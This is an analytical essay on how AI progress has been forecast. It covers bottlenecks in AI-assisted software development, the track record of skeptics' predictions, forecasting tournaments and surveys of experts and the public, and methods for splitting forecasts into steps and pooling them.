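A worker who finishes each task faster doesn't necessarily produce more of what customers want. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that when a product depends on many steps, the weakest one limits the value of the rest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested a version of this argument among more than 100,000 developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

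Developers who adopted all the available tools saved 180% more pieces of code and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished versions. In four large app stores, total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, although more apps appeared in most of the stores.

The researchers explain the shrinking gains with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, such as checking and releasing it. An elasticity this low means that more of one hardly makes up for a lack of the other. For a single step in which the two count equally, the formula is

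output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human work stays at 1 and the amount of code rises from 1 to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights on human work and code are only for illustration, and the real process has several such steps in a row.

Other evidence supports this. *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised developers' contributions by 3.6%. All these studies measure software that people publish online, and Demirer and colleagues warn that they couldn't observe programs that companies build for their own use.

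Companies can also get around a bottleneck by removing the human step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a firm that told its developers to double their output using AI. Human reviewers each still commented on about three changes a month. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

If human checking had been catching many serious errors, developers should have had to undo more of their changes, but the share they undid fell slightly. This is mildly reassuring, though the figure doesn't include mistakes nobody has found yet. It also means that the limit on output depends partly on how much unreviewed work a company will accept, which managers can change much faster than they can train reviewers.

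### The record so far

| Objection | Testable prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search can't replace a chess player's judgement (Dreyfus, 1965) | Faster search won't produce a champion | Wrong since 1997 |
| Early success isn't progress towards general intelligence (Dreyfus) | A winning chess program will lead no further | Right about Deep Blue, undecided for language models |
| AI can't solve puzzles that ordinary people can (ARC-AGI, from 2019) | Low scores on each version | Right at each launch, wrong within months or years |
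| AI needs more exploration than people do (ARC Prize, 2026) | More actions per level | Wrong for the games tested |
| AI learns too inefficiently (Bouchard, 2025) | No AGI by the end of 2034 | Undecided, but one supporting claim has failed |
| AI doesn't learn on the job (Patel, 2025) | Even odds of a solution by 2032 | Undecided |
| Reading scans isn't the whole job (Gans and colleagues, 2018) | Hospitals will still need radiologists | Right, partly because of the law |
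| Test scores overstate help with real work | Little or no speed-up for experts | Right in early 2025, probably wrong a year later |
| The weakest step limits output (Kremer, 1993) | Releases rise less than code | Right so far |

Objections that name a single task have held up less well than objections about whether AI skills transfer to real work. One reason is that a named task gives developers a target. They can train models on similar puzzles or, as OpenAI did, find which settings were lowering the score. This is harder to do for "being a good employee", which has no agreed score.

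The comparison is still unfair to the single-task objections. They were precise enough to be proven wrong, whereas a claim that AI can't do a whole job can be defended as long as AI does one part of it badly. Dreyfus's chess argument has also been open to testing for six decades, compared with less than two years for Patel's. The slowdown among developers, the only transfer objection here with a precise measurement, seems to have become outdated about as quickly as an ARC-AGI puzzle.

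The table is also a selected sample. Suppose 50 sceptics each name something different that AI won't do within five years, and each has a one in five chance of being right. About ten will be right and 40 wrong, so sceptics and enthusiasts could each later compile a long list of predictions that support their view. People remember Dreyfus's defeat at chess and Hinton's remark about radiologists because both make good stories.

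Cases without a famous quotation go unrecorded. Mousa mentions that machines now make 94% of content-moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Deciding whether a post is a threat or a joke takes context and an understanding of people, so in 2016 it would have been reasonable to expect humans to keep doing most of that work.

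## Have the public, AI experts or practised forecasters predicted AI progress best?

To find out who forecasts AI best, researchers need to ask several groups the same questions before anyone knows the answers. In the largest such comparison, experts predicted AI progress more accurately than practised forecasters, although both groups expected much too little. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and educated members of the public did far worse.

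These results concern events that did or didn't happen within about three years. Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and people's answers shift by decades depending on how the question is worded.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

score = (probability − outcome)²

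The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, generalists with an accurate record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did reach it, so a forecaster with that answer scored

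(0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Experts gave the same event an 8.6% chance, which earns a slightly better score of 0.84. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have won by less than 0.01, with a score of 0.0005 against the experts' 0.007.

A good forecaster can get a terrible score on one question, since someone who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. Averages over many questions are more informative, but only for comparing people who answered the same ones. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined tournament forecasts, while *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives superforecasters 0.081 on another set of questions, which may have been easier. Scores can also differ because some researchers add the squared error for "no" to the one for "yes", which doubles every score.

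Most superforecasters earned the title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament in the early 2010s, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and they stayed accurate for several years afterwards. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of how well people could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This advantage was measured on questions about world politics over periods of less than a year.

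### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate predictions and for arguments that helped others predict better. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

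By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred. The last row shows Brier scores calculated from these probabilities, treating each group as one forecaster.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
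| Score reached on MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average probability* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |
| *Average Brier score* | *0.82* | *0.58* |

On these four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and they were closer in every row. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, but nobody could have recommended that strategy in 2022, because it would have scored badly on all the unlikely events that didn't happen.

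The four results in the table are weaker evidence than four unrelated results would be, because all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. If they had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. At the other extreme, if any AI good enough to win the gold medal was bound to reach the other three scores, the chance of all four was the same as the chance of the medal. The superforecasters may therefore have made one large mistake about the pace of progress that affected all four forecasts.

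It would be easy to conclude that forecasters are too cautious about technology in general. The tournament's climate questions count against that:

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

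Experts predicted more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where they overestimated carbon capture sixtyfold. Perhaps people who spend their careers on a technology tend to expect a lot of it, and AI happened to progress faster than even its experts expected. Two fields are too few to establish such a tendency, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the experts' greater accuracy on AI as proof of better judgement.

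When the institute scored all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile. Some of that gap may reflect effort, because only participants spent months discussing the questions.

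Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, were at least as accurate as the individual forecasters. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events, which didn't occur, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have missed every rise in AI scores, so its good overall result isn't a reason to use it for AI. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

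AI experts don't always predict AI progress better than professional forecasters. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters, including superforecasters, predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they underestimated progress then and again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts underestimated it by even more. An older review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found it unclear whether generalist forecasters beat experts even in fields where results are easy to check. Both groups have underestimated AI progress more consistently than either has outperformed the other.

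### Did forecasters learn from their mistakes?

Since June 2025 the institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. The panellists know about the earlier surprises, so their forecasts can show whether people have adjusted.

In late 2025, experts predicted the best score that any AI would achieve on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks or months, before the forecasts were published, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

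A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the earlier leading models had solved three between them. A model able to solve 20% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six, by luck. AI may therefore have improved less than the score suggests. The forecast was still badly wrong, because the question was about the score, and forecasters should allow for luck when predicting the best result on a small test.

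In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts for METR's stricter measure, the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. This horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The middle column shows how often it would have to double to reach each group's forecast for December.

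| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Doubling time this implies | Even odds of an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast for the whole year and came within half an hour of the other two groups' forecasts.

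The superforecasters and experts seem to have relied on METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months. With the more recent doubling time of about four months, they would have predicted 6.4 hours for December. Their forecasts for an 8-hour horizon are more cautious still. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 1.5 hours to 8 hours by about September 2027. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 is close to that, but the experts' forecast of 2030 requires growth to slow sharply soon after 2026.

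A forecaster who departs this far from a trend needs a specific reason, especially after several errors in the same direction. The limits on reinforcement learning can be a good reason to expect a slowdown. Some panellists may also have doubted that METR could measure an 8-hour horizon at such a high success rate before it had built longer tasks. Technical knowledge and close contact with the data aren't enough to make forecasts accurate. A METR staff member had both, and their forecasts for 2026 looked too low within weeks.

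Superforecasters seem to have learned something. In 2022 their forecasts of AI progress were well below the experts', but in 2026 they expected an 8-hour horizon sooner than the experts did. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their rating of AI's likely impact on society by 2040 also rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts. The experts' rating started higher and remained slightly higher.

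### A forecast about forecasting

The panel also predicted when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment, which discusses these answers in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the question.

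*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably caught up. De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

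People haven't clearly fallen behind, however. In a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) calls that difference statistically insignificant, whereas the gap in the second quarter of 2025 had been 20 points. AI systems have drawn level with the professionals but not clearly overtaken them, so none of the panel's dates is wrong yet, though the public's 2033 now looks late. Of the three dates, the superforecasters' is the earliest and the public's the latest, as with the 8-hour horizon.

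### Can researchers predict results in their own field?

Working in a field should at least help people guess which new ideas will succeed. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a language model into ignoring its safety rules. The task was to predict from descriptions alone which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

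Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, and two thirds had published on their assigned topic. The majority view was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance.

The best researcher on each topic did better, and together these five got 60% right. But Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on these same answers. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get about 69% right on average, so 60% is no sign of skill. The researchers also didn't agree with each other much. They sided with the majority on their topic 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

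With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be ten points higher than the score. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging subset, so experts might do better on typical ones. But GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, got 64% of the same 45 right and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without that training it did no better than guessing. Evidently past papers contain useful clues that researchers don't pick up from reading and experience.

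People who guess poorly about single experiments may still make good forecasts for the field as a whole. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on an early survey of AI researchers, notes that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-term progress in areas like computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular. If a hundred teams try new methods each year and about twenty succeed, a forecaster can predict the yearly gain fairly well without knowing which twenty will succeed. An outsider can look up the past gains this forecast depends on, and doesn't need an expert's sense of which ideas are promising. Experts also seem to be worse at judging which ideas are promising than they would like.

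### Researchers' dates depend on the wording

The institute found essentially no connection between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The most and least accurate participants held much the same range of views. A good short-term record is therefore little help in choosing whose long-term forecast to believe, and surveys of AGI dates need to be judged on other grounds, such as whether the answers are consistent.

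The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), for which AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Some had to say when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, while the other half gave years for fixed probabilities.

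| Question put to researchers in 2023 | Date with even odds |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents name the year | About 2040 |
| Every task, respondents name the probability | About 2057 |
| Every task, both forms combined | 2047 |
| Every occupation, both forms combined | 2116 |

Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks, yet the answers differ by 69 years. The two earlier surveys in the series also had gaps of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues don't know why. People who got the occupations question had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of difficulties. They may also have thought about physical work, or about when employers would use the machines, which the question told them to ignore. Only the tasks question asked people to assume that science would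 continue without major disruption.

The respondents were AI experts, and most of them presumably work with probabilities. Ordinary respondents can be far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events.

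The date for "every task" also moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the 14 months between the last two surveys. Over that time, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents hadn't become much more optimistic about the specific tasks, so a general impression that AI was moving fast probably explains much of the 13-year change in the final date.

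In 2023, researchers expected that AI would be able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by about 2045. If GPT-5.6 Sol's reported proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in 2026 meets that standard, the forecast was about 19 years too late.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The paper also shows that experts can disagree widely in ways a single median doesn't show. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

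Experts' predicted dates haven't moved steadily earlier over time. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in 2012 and 2013 and found even odds of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts got a later date in 2016. The two surveys used different questions and different respondents, so the later date doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

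### Public expectations in America and Sweden

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans a similar question. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. Under the method AI Impacts used to combine researchers' answers, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

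The public's question used an easier standard than the researchers', which required machines to beat every human at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains the 35-year gap. In a 2017 pilot, they had asked another sample of the public about AI with the intelligence of an average person, and the answers were again much earlier than the experts'. The question format can't explain the gap either, because the public gave probabilities for fixed years, and researchers gave later dates when AI Impacts asked them that way.

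Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were only slightly more cautious, with a median of 50% by 2028. In another comparison, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among experts and 2039 among readers of a news article about AI. But in an older study, from 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions and found that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Many dates in both groups were 15 to 25 years after the prediction.

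The 2018 forecast has until 2028 to come true. If it does, the American public will have beaten the researchers by decades on the most important question, even though the educated public did very badly in the tournament. That would still be weak evidence of insight. Some people answer 50% when they mean that they have no idea, and if the earliest year on offer is ten years away, their answers put the date for even odds ten years away. Others may expect every new technology to arrive soon, which would have made them right about the Olympiad medal but wrong about carbon capture.

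The Swedish public gave nearly the opposite answer. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024, after two years of news about ChatGPT, for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, and most of those expected it to take more than 20 years. Yet 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Someone could expect superintelligence and still doubt that machines will be able to do physical jobs such as fitting a kitchen, but some respondents had probably not compared their two answers.

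The Swedish researchers asked a yes-or-no question about all jobs, including physical ones, while American respondents gave percentages for almost all tasks. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 40% chance would answer "no" in Sweden and "40%" in America. So the surveys can't show that the public has become more sceptical since 2018, or that Swedes are more sceptical than Americans. They do show that "the public expects AGI soon" and "the public doubts AGI" can both be accurate summaries of a survey.

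### Metaculus and the 2026 panel

Metaculus keeps its questions open for years and lets people change their answers, which makes changes in opinion easier to follow. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a site that campaigns against building superintelligence, lists the community's estimates from 2021 to 2023 of when the first truly general AI would arrive. Fors Connolly and colleagues give a later figure.

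| Year of forecast | Metaculus estimate for general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 10 |
| 2025 | 2031 | 6 |

Large revisions are reasonable when important news arrives, but repeated revisions in the same direction can mean that forecasters are reacting too slowly. A forecaster who expects next year's estimate to be earlier than this year's should move this year's estimate now. On their own, the community's three moves in a row toward earlier dates are only mild evidence of a slow reaction, since this would happen one time in eight if earlier and later moves were equally likely. The tournament and benchmark forecasts erred in the same direction over the same period, which makes that explanation more plausible. None of this proves that 2031 is right or that it's too late, because forecasters who have been surprised several times can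 also overcorrect.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a much later date. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

Readers can easily mistake 2050 for the date with even odds, but it leaves out the 20% chance of no agreement this century. Including that, the chance by 2050 is about

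0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The median expert gave 2065 as the year the conditional probability reaches 75%, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the 50% overall chance in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the institute collected the probability and the dates as separate answers and took the median of each.

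The panel's definition of AGI explains part of the difference from Metaculus. To qualify, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the person's cost. Metaculus requires a robot that can assemble a model car, but not AI that beats nearly all lawyers, accountants and film editors at an affordable price.

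Asking panellists what others on the panel will think can cause its own confusion. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. An answer of 20% for "rapid" could mean either a one in five chance that everybody will choose it or certainty that one fifth of the panel will. *A major flaw* (2025) criticised the wording and objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected less had no suitable option. The institute revised its report after the criticism, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question avoids the ambiguity about shares by asking only whether more than half the panel will agree.

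The 2022 tournament included an AGI question with a deadline: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts' Brier score will be 0.83 and the superforecasters' 0.98, where lower is better. If he does not, the superforecasters' score will be better by 0.008.

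## How should a forecaster weigh and combine the two kinds of knowledge?

Nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, so we can't use track records to decide how much weight to give a trend line and how much to give a bookkeeper's knowledge of bookkeeping. A forecaster can still ask whether the people making each judgement have had a chance to learn about what they are judging. She also needs a rule for combining their judgements, because different reasonable rules can produce very different forecasts from the same two opinions.

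### When does intuition deserve trust?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concluded that skilled intuition develops only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and people get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

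Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

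Forecasters can't use their confidence to tell the two situations apart. Kahneman and Klein point out that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, even when that information is poor. Someone who has read twenty articles about the same chatbot mistake may feel very sure about AI, even though they have only one observation.

Applying the two conditions to AI gives roughly these results:

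| Judgement | Regular environment? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Is this training run going wrong? | Fairly | Hours to weeks |
| Will this new colleague cope with the job? | Fairly | Weeks to months |
| Will this AI system cope with the job? | Changes with each new model | Fast for single tasks, slow for whole jobs |
| When will AGI arrive? | Unknown | None so far |

An engineer who has watched many training runs may well sense trouble before she can say what is wrong. Her skill may not extend to other judgements about AI, such as which new methods will work. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at that task. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill *fractionated expertise* and consider it normal in the professions. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly.

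A manager who has trained bookkeepers for twenty years knows what the job requires, including the parts that nobody writes down, and this knowledge is still useful when the new bookkeeper is a machine. But she learned to recognise who will succeed by working with people, who usually understand what they can explain clearly. The same may not be true of a machine, so a forecaster should trust her account of the job more than her first impression of the machine.

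Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Similarly, a manager who is sure that AI is useless may give it only trivial work and never see anything that could change her mind.

Formal rules often beat human judgement when cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formal rules did better in 63, people did better in eight, and the rest showed no difference. One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves.

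This is a good argument for writing down how to combine forecasts and then sticking to it, but not for trusting a numerical model of AGI. Kahneman and Klein say a formal rule needs a reliable, measurable outcome, many similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. AGI has several competing definitions and no past cases, and AI developers keep changing their methods.

### Are AGI dates a technical question?

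In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that technical expertise can't settle whether or when AGI will transform society, because knowing how current systems work doesn't reveal much about a system nobody has built. They think people disagree mainly about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall.

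Forecasters have been wrong both when they expected growth without limit and when they expected it to level off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The forecaster Theodore Modis prefers S-curves, which level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans are now online. Both men had data, but they went wrong by assuming a shape for the curve when early data usually fit several.

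People inside AI companies can reply that they see results nobody else sees. This gives them an advantage in short-term forecasts, especially when they can project from a series of smaller models.

Insiders' advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Suppose they see new results six months before everyone else and time horizons double every four months. They have then seen about 1.5 doublings that the public hasn't. Getting from a 16-hour horizon to a working year takes about seven doublings, and even then someone must judge whether a working year is long enough.

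Insiders also have reasons to slant what they say. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some chief executives who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would protect them from competitors. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that enthusiasm for AI rests more on political ideology than on science. Sceptics may have motives too, for example if they have spent their careers on a rival approach or if AI threatens their jobs. These possible biases affect how much a statement should change a listener's mind, but they don't show that a forecast is wrong.

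Suppose a chief executive would announce that AGI is close 90% of the time if it were true, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the announcement attracts investors either way. These figures are only illustrative. A listener who began at 50% should then move to

90 ÷ (90 + 60) = 60%

If independent evaluators with access to the same results would make a false announcement only 20% of the time, their announcement should move her estimate to 82%.

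Selection affects groups of experts even when every member is honest. Fisher and Severini note that only 31% of the people invited to Müller and Bostrom's polls replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the polls' creators. People who consider AGI a serious topic are more likely to answer questions about it, and probably also to join a company trying to build it.

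Selection also affects which sceptics give forecasts. Some of the most doubtful academics decline to discuss AGI at all, and the economist Daron Acemoglu has limited his estimates of AI's economic effects to ten years. Their absence probably makes average survey dates earlier, but we can't infer from it that they have examined the evidence for early dates and found it weak.

Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was inevitable and raced to build it first. A forecaster can therefore also treat insiders' confidence as decent evidence of what their companies will spend, even if it is poor evidence that the spending will work.

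### Splitting a forecast into steps

*Decomposition* lets a forecaster use each kind of knowledge where it is strongest. She breaks a forecast, such as whether AI will be able to do a particular job by a certain date, into steps and multiplies their probabilities.

| Step | Probability | Who can best judge it |
|---|---|---|
| A performance trend reaches a chosen threshold | 0.7 | People who know the trend and what drives it |
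| If so, the ability transfers from tests to the real job | 0.4 | People who do the job, and people who have tried AI on it |
| If both happen, AI meets the remaining requirements, such as legal permission | 0.8 | Managers, lawyers and insurers |

The answer is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 22%.

Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the chance of transfer is 40% if the trend reaches the threshold but only 10% if it falls short. Before she knows which will happen, her overall chance of transfer is

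0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 31%

If she used 31% in the second row by mistake, the final forecast would drop to 17%. The experts she consults can easily cause this error. A nurse who hears "Will AI be able to run a ward?" will probably picture today's AI, but the forecaster needs her to picture a system that has already reached the threshold.

Breaking a forecast into steps and multiplying their probabilities can produce a low number just because there are many steps. Seven steps with an 80% chance each give 21%. That is correct if each 80% is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Often it isn't, and 21% may then be too low, because whatever helps AI past the first few obstacles may help it past the others.

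The product also counts only the case where the trend holds. If AI has a 5% chance of doing the job when the trend falls short, that adds 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 percentage points, for a total of about 24%.

A forecaster can find which step deserves more research by changing one figure at a time. The product would range from 19% to 26% if the first probability varied from 0.6 to 0.8, and from 11% to 34% if the chance of transfer varied from 0.2 to 0.6. The chance of transfer adds more uncertainty, so a forecaster with those doubts should probably spend the next week watching people do the job instead of refitting the trend.

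### Pooling two probabilities

Sometimes a forecaster has two complete forecasts and no good way to break them into parts. For example, a technical model may give AI a 60% chance of doing a job by 2032, while an experienced manager gives it 10%. There are two common ways to combine them.

*Linear pooling* averages the probabilities, which gives 35%. *Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5, and 10% means odds of 0.111, so the pooled odds are

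√(1.5 × 0.111) = 0.41

which is a probability of 29%. If the forecaster trusts the technical model twice as much as the manager, she can give it twice the weight:

| Weights (model : manager) | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 35% | 29% |
| 2 : 1 | 43% | 39% |

Averaging log-odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than averaging probabilities does. For example, 1% and 0.1% are less than a percentage point apart, but their odds differ about tenfold.

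The better rule depends on why the forecasts differ. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. If one of the experts has the right model and each is equally likely to be that one, the answer is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

Averaging log-odds would give 3.2%, which is too low in that situation. The same reasoning applies to two technical models with incompatible assumptions.

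Averaging log-odds is more suitable when both people may be partly right because they have noticed different things. On typical questions, it makes little difference whether the forecaster averages log-odds or probabilities. Across 856 resolved Metaculus questions, averages of log-odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for averages of probabilities.

Neither average fully combines separate evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each independently finds evidence that moves them to 70%. Both averages are 70%, but someone with all the evidence would be at 84%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that, for this reason, a weighted average of differing forecasts is always less accurate than it could be. It recommends *extremizing*, or moving the average further from what people would have predicted before seeing any evidence.

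That starting point matters a great deal for AI. If the two sources have entirely separate evidence, the rule is

combined odds = first odds × second odds ÷ starting odds

If the model and the manager both started at 50%, their forecasts of 60% and 10% combine to 14%. If both started at 20%, the model's forecast reflects strong evidence in favour and the manager's only weak evidence against, so they combine to 40%.

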